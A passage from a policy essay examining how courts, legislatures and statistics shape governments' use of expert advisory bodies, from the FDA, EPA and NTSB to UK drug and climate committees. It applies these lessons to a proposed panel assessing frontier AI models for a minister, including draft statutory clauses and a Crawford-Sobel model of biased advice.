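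| Duty to consult | UK drugs council | The legislature | Courts |
| Duty to respond | NTSB; DNFSB | The legislature | Mainly the legislature and the press |
| Duty to justify | CASAC; UK Climate Change Committee | The legislature | Courts |

### How European judges treat scientific advice

Judges may demand reasons for a decision even when no statute requires them. The leading European example is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, which concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Denmark banned it in feed because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people.

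The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition about the risk. In July 1998 the committee replied that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. In December the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, banned the drug across the Union anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of the drug, challenged the ban in court.

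The Court of First Instance dismissed Pfizer's application in September 2002 (Times Higher Education's *Pfizer Animal Health SA v Council of the European Union* (2002) reproduces the ruling). The judges held that the committee's job was to supply the facts for an informed decision, and that the institutions could reject its conclusions. But they required an institution that disregards a scientific opinion to compare its findings with those in the opinion and to give specific reasons of at least the same scientific quality (Segnana (2002) quotes this condition in *The Precautionary Principle*).

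The Council met this standard partly by relying on several points in the committee's own analysis and drawing a more cautious conclusion from them. It could also cite other studies, though none of them settled the question.

A week after the committee's opinion appeared, Denmark submitted a new study in which resistance had passed between bacteria in live rats. The committee responded only that the study did "not bring new information to the subject". The judges held that this remark was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had not adopted it under its rules of procedure or given reasons. A court might likewise give no weight to a two-line email from an AI panel working quickly, even if it gets a minister's attention.

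The judges also came close to creating a duty to consult. The legislation let the institutions withdraw an additive without consulting the committee, but Segnana reports that the court would accept this only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. The court found such circumstances for the rat study because the institutions already had the committee's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments.

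EU medicines law ties advice even more closely to the decision. The Commission must decide on a new drug within 15 days of receiving the opinion of the EU's medicines committee, according to the regulation quoted in a judgment on the legal database BAILII. In a 2019 case about a schizophrenia drug, the judges held that a company could not ask them to annul the opinion itself. But they treated the committee's findings as part of the Commission's reasons, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2019). A mistake in the advice can therefore make the decision easier to challenge in court. An AI panel whose findings had this role would need to write them to withstand scrutiny by opposing lawyers as well as to inform the minister.

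### An American court and the EPA's reasons

In the European case, the government had been more cautious than its scientists. The opposite happened in the United States in 2006, when the EPA reviewed its limits on fine particles, the tiny specks of soot and other pollution that damage hearts and lungs. CASAC recommended lowering the annual average limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to between 13 and 14, but the EPA kept it at 15.

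In March 2008 Henry Waxman, who chaired the House oversight committee, wrote to the EPA's head to demand an explanation for the decision, as *Chairman Waxman Requests Explanation for EPA’s Decision to Ignore Scientific Experts* (2008) records. Several states and environmental groups also sued, which led to the D.C. Circuit's judgment in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009).

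The dispute was about how to use three studies of short-term exposure. They had linked brief exposure to harm in Phoenix, a Californian county and eight Canadian cities, even though the annual average in these places was below 15. CASAC and the EPA's own staff thought the studies should influence the annual limit. The EPA did not dispute the results, but said it was "more appropriate" to use them for its separate daily limit.

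The judges found this inadequate. The EPA had used short-term studies to set the annual limit in 1997, and it had not properly explained why it changed its mind. It had also failed to show that the daily limit would protect people in cities where the air was fairly dirty all year but seldom very dirty on any one day. The D.C. Circuit sent the annual limit back for the EPA to reconsider.

The agency lost although American courts give it an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific data. According to the law blog Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), the judges repeatedly emphasised that CASAC and the staff agreed that a lower limit was needed. A minister would similarly find it harder to dismiss a panel or a testing institute if the two agreed.

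The judges also refused to consider another letter that CASAC wrote to the EPA on 29 September 2006, shortly after the agency's head had signed the rule, because it was not part of the record on which he had decided. On the same principle, they ignored an argument that the EPA's lawyers had first made in court. An AI panel therefore needs to put its objections in writing before the minister decides, and she needs to write down her real reasons at the time.

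Neither court let the scientists decide how much risk to accept, and what each would expect of the minister depends partly on whether she disagrees with the panel about facts or about values. Suppose she wants to let the model through even though the panel puts *p* at 25%. If she thinks the true figure is 5%, she is making a scientific claim and needs scientific reasons. If she accepts 25% but considers a needless delay as bad as a missed attack, her threshold is 50% and her disagreement is political. She would still have to state that judgment, but a court should be slower to second-guess it. Both the EU's precautionary principle and the American requirement of "an adequate margin of safety" favour caution, so a minister who wants to take more risk than her experts advise may find her decision harder to defend than one who wants to take less.

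Advisers who blur the two kinds of judgement lose some of this legal protection. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the same American court upheld the EPA's 2008 health-based ozone limit, although it was weaker than CASAC had recommended. The judges reasoned that CASAC had not made clear whether its recommendation rested on science alone or also on a policy view about the right safety margin. If the experts had said clearly that harm was likely at a given level, the EPA would have had to give a scientific answer.

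### What winning in court achieves

A court that finds the reasons inadequate may leave the decision in force. The annual limit for fine particles stayed at 15 after the 2009 judgment. The judges kept it because cancelling it would have left people with less protection, according to McGuireWoods' *DC Circuit Remands USEPA's 2006 PM2.5 NAAQS*, a law firm's summary. Almost three years later, EPA (2012) was still defending its pace, arguing in a brief that it had responded to the ruling "in good faith". It lowered the limit to 12 that December, more than six years after the decision the states had challenged. By then there was also a new administration and newer research, so the judgment was only part of the reason.

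Six years is far too long for a dispute over one AI model. The practical value of a duty to justify probably comes earlier, when government lawyers warn a minister that her explanation would not survive a lawsuit, though this effect is hard to measure.

Someone also needs the right to sue. American states and environmental groups could challenge a lax limit on pollution. In the EU, a company whose product the authorities ban can usually go to court, as Pfizer did, but people who fear that a product is dangerous seldom have the direct and individual stake that EU law requires. An AI developer could therefore sue if the Commission restricted its model, but hospitals and patients would struggle to find a decision they could challenge if the Commission closed an alert without acting. A duty enforced only through lawsuits would protect developers from overly cautious decisions better than it would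 protect the public from lax ones.

### Removing advisers and cutting their money

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Its board had equal numbers from both parties, and the office produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to health care. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended the office's funding of roughly $22 million a year to show that Congress could cut its own spending. The office closed that September. Congress never repealed the statute, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money.

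No clause can force a later legislature to fund an advisory body, but some can make a cut more visible. Since 2017 the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has had to send Congress a letter each year certifying that the president's proposed budget is enough for its mission. If the board cannot honestly certify this, it has an official opportunity to explain why.

British drug law protected the council's right to give advice, but it did not protect members from dismissal for what they said. In 2009 Home Secretary Alan Johnson dismissed the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, after Nutt argued in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD. Johnson held that nobody could be a government adviser and also campaign against government policy. Nutt was mostly comparing harms, the subject he was there to advise on, though he also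 criticised ministers' decisions.

Several members resigned in protest. At the time, the Act required the council to include people from particular professions, and when its veterinary expert left the following March, critics asked whether the remaining members could lawfully advise on a ban on mephedrone, a new stimulant. Parliament removed that requirement in 2011. The episode gave the remaining members a little bargaining power for a few months, and it prompted the government to publish principles on how ministers should treat independent advisers. Under the principles, ministers should respect academic freedom, but the principles are not law, so a dismissed adviser could not use them to get her post back.

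The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who should get which vaccines, and federal laws tie insurance coverage and free vaccines for poorer children to its recommendations. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members, accusing them of conflicts of interest, and two days later he named eight replacements. The members had fixed terms, but no law stopped him from ending them early.

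The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over changes to vaccine policy, and later extended the case to the new committee. They relied on the same balance rule as in the policing case. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, in Boston, suspended most of the new appointments and the new committee's votes because he thought the groups were likely to prove that Kennedy had broken FACA. The order was preliminary, and the health department said it expected a higher court to overturn it. The order did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had removed, whose dismissals were much harder for the lawsuit to challenge than the new appointments.

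Administrations of both parties have replaced entire scientific committees. Biden's EPA dismissed every member of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 2021, saying that it wanted to undo the previous administration's interference, and Trump's did the same in January 2025. The duty to explain departures from the committee's advice remained in force throughout, but it constrains an agency much less when the agency has just chosen all the advisers.

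Fixed grounds for removal help protect advisers, although US courts may not enforce them. By law the president may remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without publicly giving any of these reasons, and Brown sued. In several orders that year the Supreme Court let the president keep members of other independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. A purely advisory body might have a stronger legal argument because its members exercise no executive power, but it could still lose.

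A president can also weaken a board without removing anyone. The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum, so a president could stop it from acting by leaving seats empty. The 2016 version of its law reduced this risk by letting members stay past the end of their terms until successors arrived.

### Why binding advice brings more political control

The Supreme Court's decision in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) suggests that if Congress made an AI panel's findings binding, politicians would gain more control over the panel's experts.

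The case concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, 16 volunteer experts who review the evidence for cancer screening, preventive drugs and similar services. Doctors and insurers were free to ignore its recommendations until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most private insurers to pay in full for any service the task force rated A or B. By law, its members and their recommendations must be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure".

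Braidwood, a Texas company that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs, argued that the members now held too much power. Under the Constitution, people in continuing posts who exercise significant federal authority are "officers". The president must nominate the most senior officers, and the Senate must confirm them. A department head may appoint inferior officers if Congress allows it, but someone more senior must supervise their work. An adviser whose opinion has no legal force is normally not an officer, so these rules don't apply to her.

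The Supreme Court ruled six to three in June 2025 that the members were inferior officers and that the health secretary could lawfully appoint them. The majority reasoned that he controlled them because he could dismiss them at will and could review and block a recommendation before insurers had to comply, which is at least a year after it comes out. In the majority's view, the word "independent" did not remove either power.

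The court read the law as giving a politician final authority over the experts' ratings, so the ratings kept their legal force and patients kept their free screening. Less than two weeks later, Kennedy postponed the task force's next meeting.

An American panel whose finding automatically delayed an AI model would face the same choice. Either the president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, which could take months and make each appointment a party contest, or a department head would appoint and supervise them and could block the finding. The Constitution requires neither arrangement for a panel that only advises. Congress could still require the president to consult such a panel and publish his reasons, because the decision would remain his.

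This argument is specific to American constitutional law. The British Parliament could give an expert body binding powers and protect its members from dismissal in the same Act. But the European judges in the Pfizer case shared the concern, holding that scientific legitimacy "is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Any government will want more say in appointing experts who can stop a product than in appointing experts who can only advise against it.

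### Model clauses for a frontier AI body

The clauses below are for a body that a legislature creates to assess frontier AI models, with the minister keeping the final decision. The deadlines are much shorter than the DNFSB's because the minister may have only weeks before a release. The reply clause's standard of reasoning comes from the Pfizer judgment. In the United States, courts could strike down the limits on removing members, so the publication clause matters more there because a president who replaces the members cannot withdraw what they have already published.

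1. Tenure. Members serve a single term of five years, and one-fifth of the terms end each year. The minister may remove a member only for incapacity, serious misconduct or a conflict of interest that the member failed to disclose, and must first send written reasons to the legislature. A member whose term has ended may stay for up to one year until a successor takes office.

2. Evidence. The body has prompt and unfettered access to every test result, incident report and company document that the government holds on a frontier AI model. If the body needs more, the minister must order the developer to supply it within seven days, or give the body written reasons for refusing.

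3. Publication. The body may assess any frontier AI model on its own initiative. It sends its finding to the minister and publishes it seven days later, with the members' individual estimates, their dissents and the main uncertainties. It does not need anyone's consent. It must state separately any view on how much risk is acceptable.

4. Deadline for reply. Within 14 days of receiving a finding, the minister must publish a statement of whether she accepts it and what she will do. If she disputes a fact, she must give reasons of a scientific quality at least equal to the body's. If she accepts the facts but decides against acting on them, she must state the considerations that outweighed the risk. If the body certifies that a threat is imminent or severe, it also sends the finding to the head of government, who must reply within three days.

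5. Exception for secrets. The body may withhold from the public only details that would help an attacker, expose intelligence sources or reveal a trade secret. It must publish the rest and disclose that it has left something out. It gives the full finding, and the minister gives her full reply, to a committee of the legislature whose members may read classified material. The deadlines in clause 4 still apply.

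## How often governments follow advice

A legislature that required the minister to answer her panel within 14 days would want to know whether such duties make governments follow more advice. The FDA does what its drug committees recommend nearly nine times in ten, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has put its acceptance rate at about 82%. Both figures measure how often decisions match the advice. It is much harder to measure influence, which is whether the decision would have been different without the advice.

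### Agreement without influence

Suppose a minister and a panel each say yes to 90% of AI models, but never speak to each other or look at the same evidence. They both say yes to 81% of the models (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree 82% of the time even though the panel has no effect on the minister's decisions.

A more useful measure is the approval rate after favourable advice minus the approval rate after unfavourable advice. In this example the minister approves 90% of models whatever the panel advises, so the difference is zero. If she always followed the panel's advice, the difference would be 100 percentage points.

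This measure can also mislead. Suppose the panel and the minister still never speak, but both read the same test results and approve a model only if it withstood every attack. The difference is then 100 points, even though the panel has changed nothing. The measure can miss real influence too. If the panel's "no" leads the developer to add safeguards and the minister then approves the model, the record shows only that she approved it against advice.

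### What the FDA did after its committees voted

The FDA has no legal duty to follow an advisory committee's vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with the agency's later actions, 262 (88%) matched. Most of these votes were about approving new drugs.

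| New drugs | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favourable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Approved after an unfavourable vote | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Difference | 73 points | 63 points |
| Agreement | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 55% | 62% |

The last column excludes eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. The bottom row shows the agreement expected if the FDA had approved the same share of drugs but ignored both the votes and the evidence behind them. Actual agreement was far higher, so the votes and decisions were clearly linked, though the shared evidence could explain much of the link. With more time, agreement rose slightly while the difference fell by ten points, because the FDA kept approving drugs from both groups.

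Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable committee vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New trial results may have justified many of the late approvals, but the agency seldom went back to the committee, so its members usually couldn't assess the new data. In six cases the agency did go back, the committee changed its vote to yes, and the FDA approved the drug. The agency sometimes didn't wait for new data, as when it approved the cancer drug selinexor before a trial had produced the results that the committee wanted to see first.

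The FDA can also look stricter or more lenient than its advisers depending on when its decisions are counted. After a year, it had held back 22 new drugs that a committee supported and approved 8 that a committee opposed. By November 2022, it was holding back 5 that a committee supported and had approved 20 that a committee opposed. An earlier study by Audrey Zhang and two colleagues, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), found that the FDA departed from the advice in 22% of 376 voting meetings between 2008 and 2015. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21. But 48 of the 62 concerned new products, and 29 of those products later won approval.

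In Zhang's study, the FDA followed advice less often when it concerned safety measures for products already on the market. The agency departed from the advice in 13 of 27 such cases, and in 12 of them it had not adopted a recommended measure within a year. The later study found agreement in 23 of 26 safety votes, but it covered only prescription drugs and usually gave the agency several years to act. Zhang's figure is the better guide for an AI panel that warns about a model already in use, because a year is a long time to leave a dangerous model available.

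Zhang and her colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided. They found no such link with members' conflicts of interest, statements by public speakers or media coverage.

An agency that chooses its advisers might choose people who agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough test of this. Half of the voting members at the 88 meetings it covers were temporary members, who join for particular meetings. The majority view among these members matched the FDA's decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. Picking friendly advisers would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

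### Three votes in July 2026

To judge whether advice influenced a government, one needs to know what the government intended to do before it heard the advice. The FDA's records show this for Tudriqev, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma. The agency had rejected it in July 2025 and again in April 2026. Days before an advisory committee met in July 2026, FDA reviewers called the data from the main trial "not interpretable", as BioSpace's *Third time's the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* reports. The committee nevertheless voted 10 to 3 in favour of the treatment.

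A week later, on 6 August, the FDA approved the drug. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* describes an internal memo of that date, which shows that the reviewers had agreed on a third rejection and that a senior official overruled them, giving considerable weight to the committee's vote. This is good evidence that the vote influenced the decision. It isn't conclusive, because the agency's new leaders had said publicly that they wanted more committee meetings and may have been leaning towards approval when they called this one. It is too early to tell whether the committee was right. The FDA (2026) reported that 24% of the patients it evaluated had responded to the treatment, but the trial had no comparison group, and the main results of the confirmatory trial are not due until 2030.

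A day earlier, the same committee had voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA's briefing documents had already concluded that the trial missed its main goals, according to BioSpace's *FDA reviewers vote against approval of Capricor’s DMD therapy*. The agency rejected the therapy in November and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (quoted in Wu (2026), *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). A study of how often the FDA agrees with its committees would count both drugs as cases of the agency following advice, although the agency would probably have rejected deramiocel without any committee.

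Another committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides that month, despite little evidence that they work or are safe (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favours these unapproved drugs, and *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported before the vote that some of the panel's experts promoted them. If the FDA now eases its restrictions, the decision will reflect the choice of panel members more than the panel's influence.

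### How often the FDA asks

A follow rate leaves out every decision on which the government never asked for advice. Advisory committees considered 55% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2010 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Even if the FDA had followed every vote, the committees could have influenced very few of the 2021 approvals. The share fell even though a 2007 law requires the agency either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain why it did not. A duty to consult seems weak if the agency can meet it with a short explanation.

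The FDA's best-known departure from an advisory vote also came that year. Ten of the 11 committee members opposed Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and several resigned when the agency approved it anyway.

The number of committee meetings fell by another 65% from 2024 to 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought*. Between July 2025 and the end of April 2026, no committee met to consider a drug application. A senior FDA official told reporters that the meetings were costly and slow and that some members didn't do the reading. A management consultant quoted in Manalac's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (2026) pointed instead to rapid turnover among agency leaders and stricter limits on people with industry ties.

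The meetings resumed on 30 April, when the cancer committee voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca application and 7 to 1 for another. More meetings followed after the commissioner and the heads of the two main review centres left. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* attributes the revival largely to their successors. At the time, the committee that would judge Tudriqev and deramiocel had only four standing members. In September the FDA (2026) began a national recruitment drive to fill vacancies across its committees. The agency's use of advice fell and recovered within about 18 months, mostly because its leaders changed.

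Some researchers want Congress to require the FDA to consult advisory committees on certain decisions, as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to RAPS's *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. This would also make the rate at which the FDA follows advice more informative, because the agency could no longer avoid consulting committees it expected to disagree with.

### Advice that requires a reply

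**Transport safety.** The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tracks each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. The board itself judges whether the recipient's action was acceptable. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

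These rates are probably steady because they are cumulative. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gives nearly the same success rate, almost 82%, for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. Even if recipients refused every one of 300 new recommendations in a year, the rate would fall by only two points, so the series cannot show whether recipients became more or less cooperative.

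The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives most of the board's aviation advice. In a fact sheet quoted by Pimentel, an aviation journalist, the FAA says that the two agencies agree on a course of action about 80% of the time. Reporters for InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reviewed the 1,396 recommendations that the board had sent the FAA since 2000 and found that, in nearly 25% of cases, the board had classed the response as unacceptable or replaced the recommendation after a later crash. The rest were not necessarily successes, because recommendations can stay open for years.

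The railway regulator has a much worse record. It had acted on only 5 of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The same duty to respond covers advice to both regulators, because both belong to the Transportation Department.

A government can also accept a recommendation without carrying it out. The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026 after investigating the mid-air collision near Reagan National Airport. Six months later, it complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", although it praised Congress for taking up some of them.

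**Nuclear weapons plants.** An acceptance rate is harder to calculate for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), because the energy secretary can accept part of a recommendation. In 2014 the Energy Department accepted a recommendation on emergency response but told the board it would need more than the required year to finish the work (Jacobson and Fletcher, 2014, *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*). The department rejected another on protecting workers from fires and explosions at a tritium plant (Leone, 2019, *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*).

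The 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety rules, which the secretary partly accepted, took 20 months to settle. The board took almost a year of that to revise and reaffirm its advice, according to the Department of Energy.

An acceptance rate would also miss problems that the board never got to examine. In July 2026 the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that it was having the most significant difficulties in its history in getting information, and that the department had refused it both orally and in writing. A department could improve its acceptance rate by withholding evidence that would lead to awkward recommendations.

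**Climate policy.** British ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets at or very close to the level that the Climate Change Committee advised, but were much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In its 2019 progress report, the committee found that the government had fully delivered only one of the 25 headline policies it had recommended a year earlier, and had made no progress on ten. A budget can be popular because it takes effect years later and leaves the difficult choices to other ministers, whereas a policy on home heating requires spending and loses votes immediately.

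### Does a duty to respond raise uptake?

The table compares the bodies by legal status. Its percentages measure different things, so they cannot serve as a ranking.

| Adviser and recipient | Recipient's duty | Who judged the result | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees on new drugs | None to follow or answer the vote | Academic researchers | 86% agreement after one year | Median of 74 days from favourable vote to approval |
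| NTSB, all recipients | Reply required of the Transportation Secretary, requested from others | NTSB | About 82% accepted, apparently since 1967 | Usually several years |
| NTSB to the FAA | Reply with reasons | NTSB; journalists counted | Nearly 25% unacceptable or superseded since 2000 | Usually several years |
| NTSB to the railway regulator | Reply with reasons | Journalism centre | Action on 5 of 81 | Usually several years |
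| DNFSB to the Energy Department | Reply, then reasons for a final refusal | No overall rate | One accepted, one partly accepted and one rejected in the three cases above | 20 months to settle one dispute |
| Climate Change Committee on carbon budgets | Consult, and justify departures | Comparison of advice with law | First six at or near the advised level | Set years ahead |
| Climate Change Committee on policies | Reply by a fixed date | The committee | 1 of 25 fully delivered | Within a year |

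These figures give little support to the claim that a duty to respond raises uptake. The FDA has no such duty, and it agrees with its advisers about as often as NTSB recipients accept the board's recommendations. The two transport regulators have the same duty but very different records. However, the figures don't show that the duty is useless, because the railway regulator might have done less without it.

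The FDA's record of following its committees' advice can't be fairly compared with transport regulators' record of following the NTSB's, because accepting advice can require much more work and spending in transport. The FDA has to decide on each drug application anyway, and approving one requires little further work from the agency. A transport regulator that accepts a recommendation may need years to write a rule, and airlines or railways may have to buy new equipment. The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to its committees, while the NTSB chooses its own recommendations and can repeat one that regulators have resisted for years. An AI panel that could give advice on its own initiative would be more like the NTSB. A minister might accept 95% of its advice only because the panel avoided asking for anything difficult.

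A better test would follow one adviser before and after its legal powers changed. Coroners in England and Wales are nearly such a case. After an inquest, they can write to a hospital, company or government department about a danger that could cause more deaths. Recipients had no duty to reply until July 2008, when new rules gave them 56 days. But the Ministry of Justice only began collecting the reports and replies then, so there is no good record of what recipients did before. A legislature that wants to learn whether its AI law changes what ministers do with advice should therefore start keeping records before the duty to respond takes effect.

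Researchers could also use the NTSB's public database to study whether having to reply affects how often recipients follow advice. The board sends similar safety advice to federal regulators, which must reply, and to companies, which don't have to. Researchers would have to match recommendations by cost and subject, or they would mostly be measuring other differences between regulators and companies.

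A duty to respond still exposes inaction, which is worth having even if nobody can show that it changes decisions.

### What governments would have to record about AI advice

Nobody can yet calculate a meaningful rate at which governments follow advice on frontier AI. The public record contains only a few separate episodes. For example, the EU's panel supplied questions for the AI Office's letters, and Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee a day after the AI Security Institute wrote to him. No public list exists of the decisions that the American centre's evaluations were meant to inform, so it is unclear whether the Mythos case, in which the tests seem to have had little influence, was typical.

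Even with complete records, estimates of how often governments follow advice would be uncertain for some years, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose a panel assesses 12 models in its first year. It supports the release of eight, and the minister allows seven of them. It opposes the release of the other four, and she allows two. The approval rates for the two groups differ by 37.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +74 points, so the panel could have had no influence or a great deal.

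A record of what the minister intended would be more useful. Before she opened the panel's finding, she would write down her provisional decision and reasons, and her office would deposit the note with a parliamentary clerk. If she had planned to allow the model and then delayed it after reading the panel's 25% estimate, that one case would be fairly strong evidence of influence, much like the FDA reviewers' memo on Tudriqev. She could cheat by recording a view she didn't hold, but she would risk embarrassment if the clerk later published the notes.

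The model clauses would already put the panel's estimates and the minister's reasons on record. The government would also need to keep:

- the exact question it asked;
- what the minister eventually did, and when;
- any changes the developer made to the model after the panel reported;
- decisions on which it didn't ask for advice, and requests for evidence that it refused.

The last of these would be the easiest to leave out. At the FDA, the drop in questions sent to committees was a bigger change than any shift in how often the agency followed their advice.

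## Why executives consult advisers and act on what they say

The leaders of the FDA choose whether to convene an advisory committee and, once it has voted, whether to follow the vote. The minister with the AI model has the same two choices. Her reasons for consulting experts may have little to do with her reasons for following their advice, because consulting them can be useful to her whatever they say.

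### Reasons to ask

Officials sometimes consult advisers because they don't know something. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower needed to know how far American missiles had fallen behind. Most of the people who could tell him worked for armed services and contractors that wanted bigger budgets. Within weeks he had brought a group of scientists, the President's Science Advisory Committee, into the White House and made James Killian, the president of MIT, his science adviser. In his memoirs, Killian recalled Eisenhower saying that these scientists were one of the few groups in Washington that seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves.

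An official may also know the answer already and need other people to believe it. In 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, publicly linked smoking to lung cancer, with little effect. In 1962 his successor, Luther Terry, set up a committee to review the evidence. He let health organisations and the tobacco industry's own institute strike any name off the list of candidates, and he excluded everyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The committee's ten experts concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Because the industry had approved every member, it could not easily accuse them of bias. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believed smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, though the report was only one of several causes.

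Advisers can provide political cover for unpopular decisions. The Pentagon had more bases than it needed in the 1980s, but members of Congress fought every closure in their own districts. In May 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci chartered a commission of experts to choose the bases. Their knowledge mattered less than the fact that they did not face re-election. Under a law that Congress passed that October, Carlucci had to accept the whole list or none of it. The commission proposed 86 closures in December, he accepted them, and nobody in Congress had to vote to close a particular base.

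An executive can consult advisers to delay a decision. In November 2009 the British government asked Lord Browne, a former head of BP, to review university funding, and the Conservative opposition agreed to the review. He reported in October 2010, five months after a general election, so neither large party had to tell students before the vote what it would charge them.

An adviser can often guess a minister's motive from the terms of the request. If the minister wants to know whether a model can attack a network, she will ask for an answer before the model's release date. If she wants to postpone the subject, she will probably choose a broad question and a deadline after the next election. Advisers may still have good reasons to accept a request meant to delay, because the report can influence whoever is in office when it arrives.

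### Reasons not to ask

Executives find unwelcome advice harder to ignore once it is in writing. In 1969 President Richard Nixon's science office asked a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin to review the supersonic airliner that the government was helping to fund. The panel recommended ending the support. The administration kept the report secret and continued to ask Congress for money, so Garwin testified against the aircraft without disclosing the report's contents. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The administration released the report that summer after citizens sued for it.

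A minister who asks for advice can also lose control over timing. On 21 September 2020, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised British ministers on Covid-19, recommended that they consider a short lockdown. Prime Minister Boris Johnson chose milder measures. The government published SAGE's minutes on 12 October, a few hours after he announced a new system of local restrictions, and the next day's news was largely about the advice he had not followed.

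Two months before that, the Treasury had announced a scheme to pay half the bill for restaurant meals eaten early in the week. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists had not seen the scheme before the announcement. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, replied that the government had already taken advice on reopening restaurants and that this was a small policy within that plan. He may have believed this, but asking SAGE would also have produced a document his opponents could quote.

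Ministers have more reason to avoid seeking advice on AI than on most subjects, because a published finding about one model can move a company's share price and annoy a foreign government. A duty to consult advisers and a power for advisers to report on their own initiative both help, because neither depends on the minister wanting an answer.

### What an adviser with different aims can credibly tell a minister

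Suppose the minister consults an adviser who is a little more cautious than she is. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much she could learn from such an adviser.

In their model, the adviser knows the true state of the world, a number between 0 and 1, and the minister does not. In the standard case every value is equally likely. The minister wants her decision to equal the state, while the adviser wants it to equal the state plus a bias, *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one they wanted. The minister knows *b* but cannot check what the adviser tells her, and the adviser's message affects their losses only through her decision.

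A minister is deciding how long to delay the model, from 0 to 100 days. The state is the delay she would choose if she knew what the adviser knows, divided by 100. The adviser would prefer a delay 10 days longer than that, so *b* = 0.1.

An exact figure would not be credible. If the minister believed it, the adviser would add 10 days. Once the minister learned to subtract 10, the adviser would add 20, and so on.

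A vaguer message can work. Suppose the adviser may say only "short" or "long", and the boundary between them is at *a*. The minister then chooses the middle of the range she has been told about, which is *a*/2 after "short" and (1 + *a*)/2 after "long". For the adviser to be honest on both sides of the boundary, the two decisions must be equally attractive to her when the state is exactly *a*. Her preferred decision there, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

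*a* + *b* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, which gives *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, or 30 days. The minister delays the model by 15 days if the adviser says "short" and by 65 if the adviser says "long". When the true figure is 30 days, the adviser wants a delay of 40, which is 25 days from either decision, so the adviser has no reason to lie.

At *b* = 0.25 the boundary reaches zero, so the adviser would say "long" whatever she knew, and the minister should ignore her. More generally, an adviser can use *N* credible messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. That allows up to two messages at a bias of 0.1, three at 0.05 and seven at 0.01.

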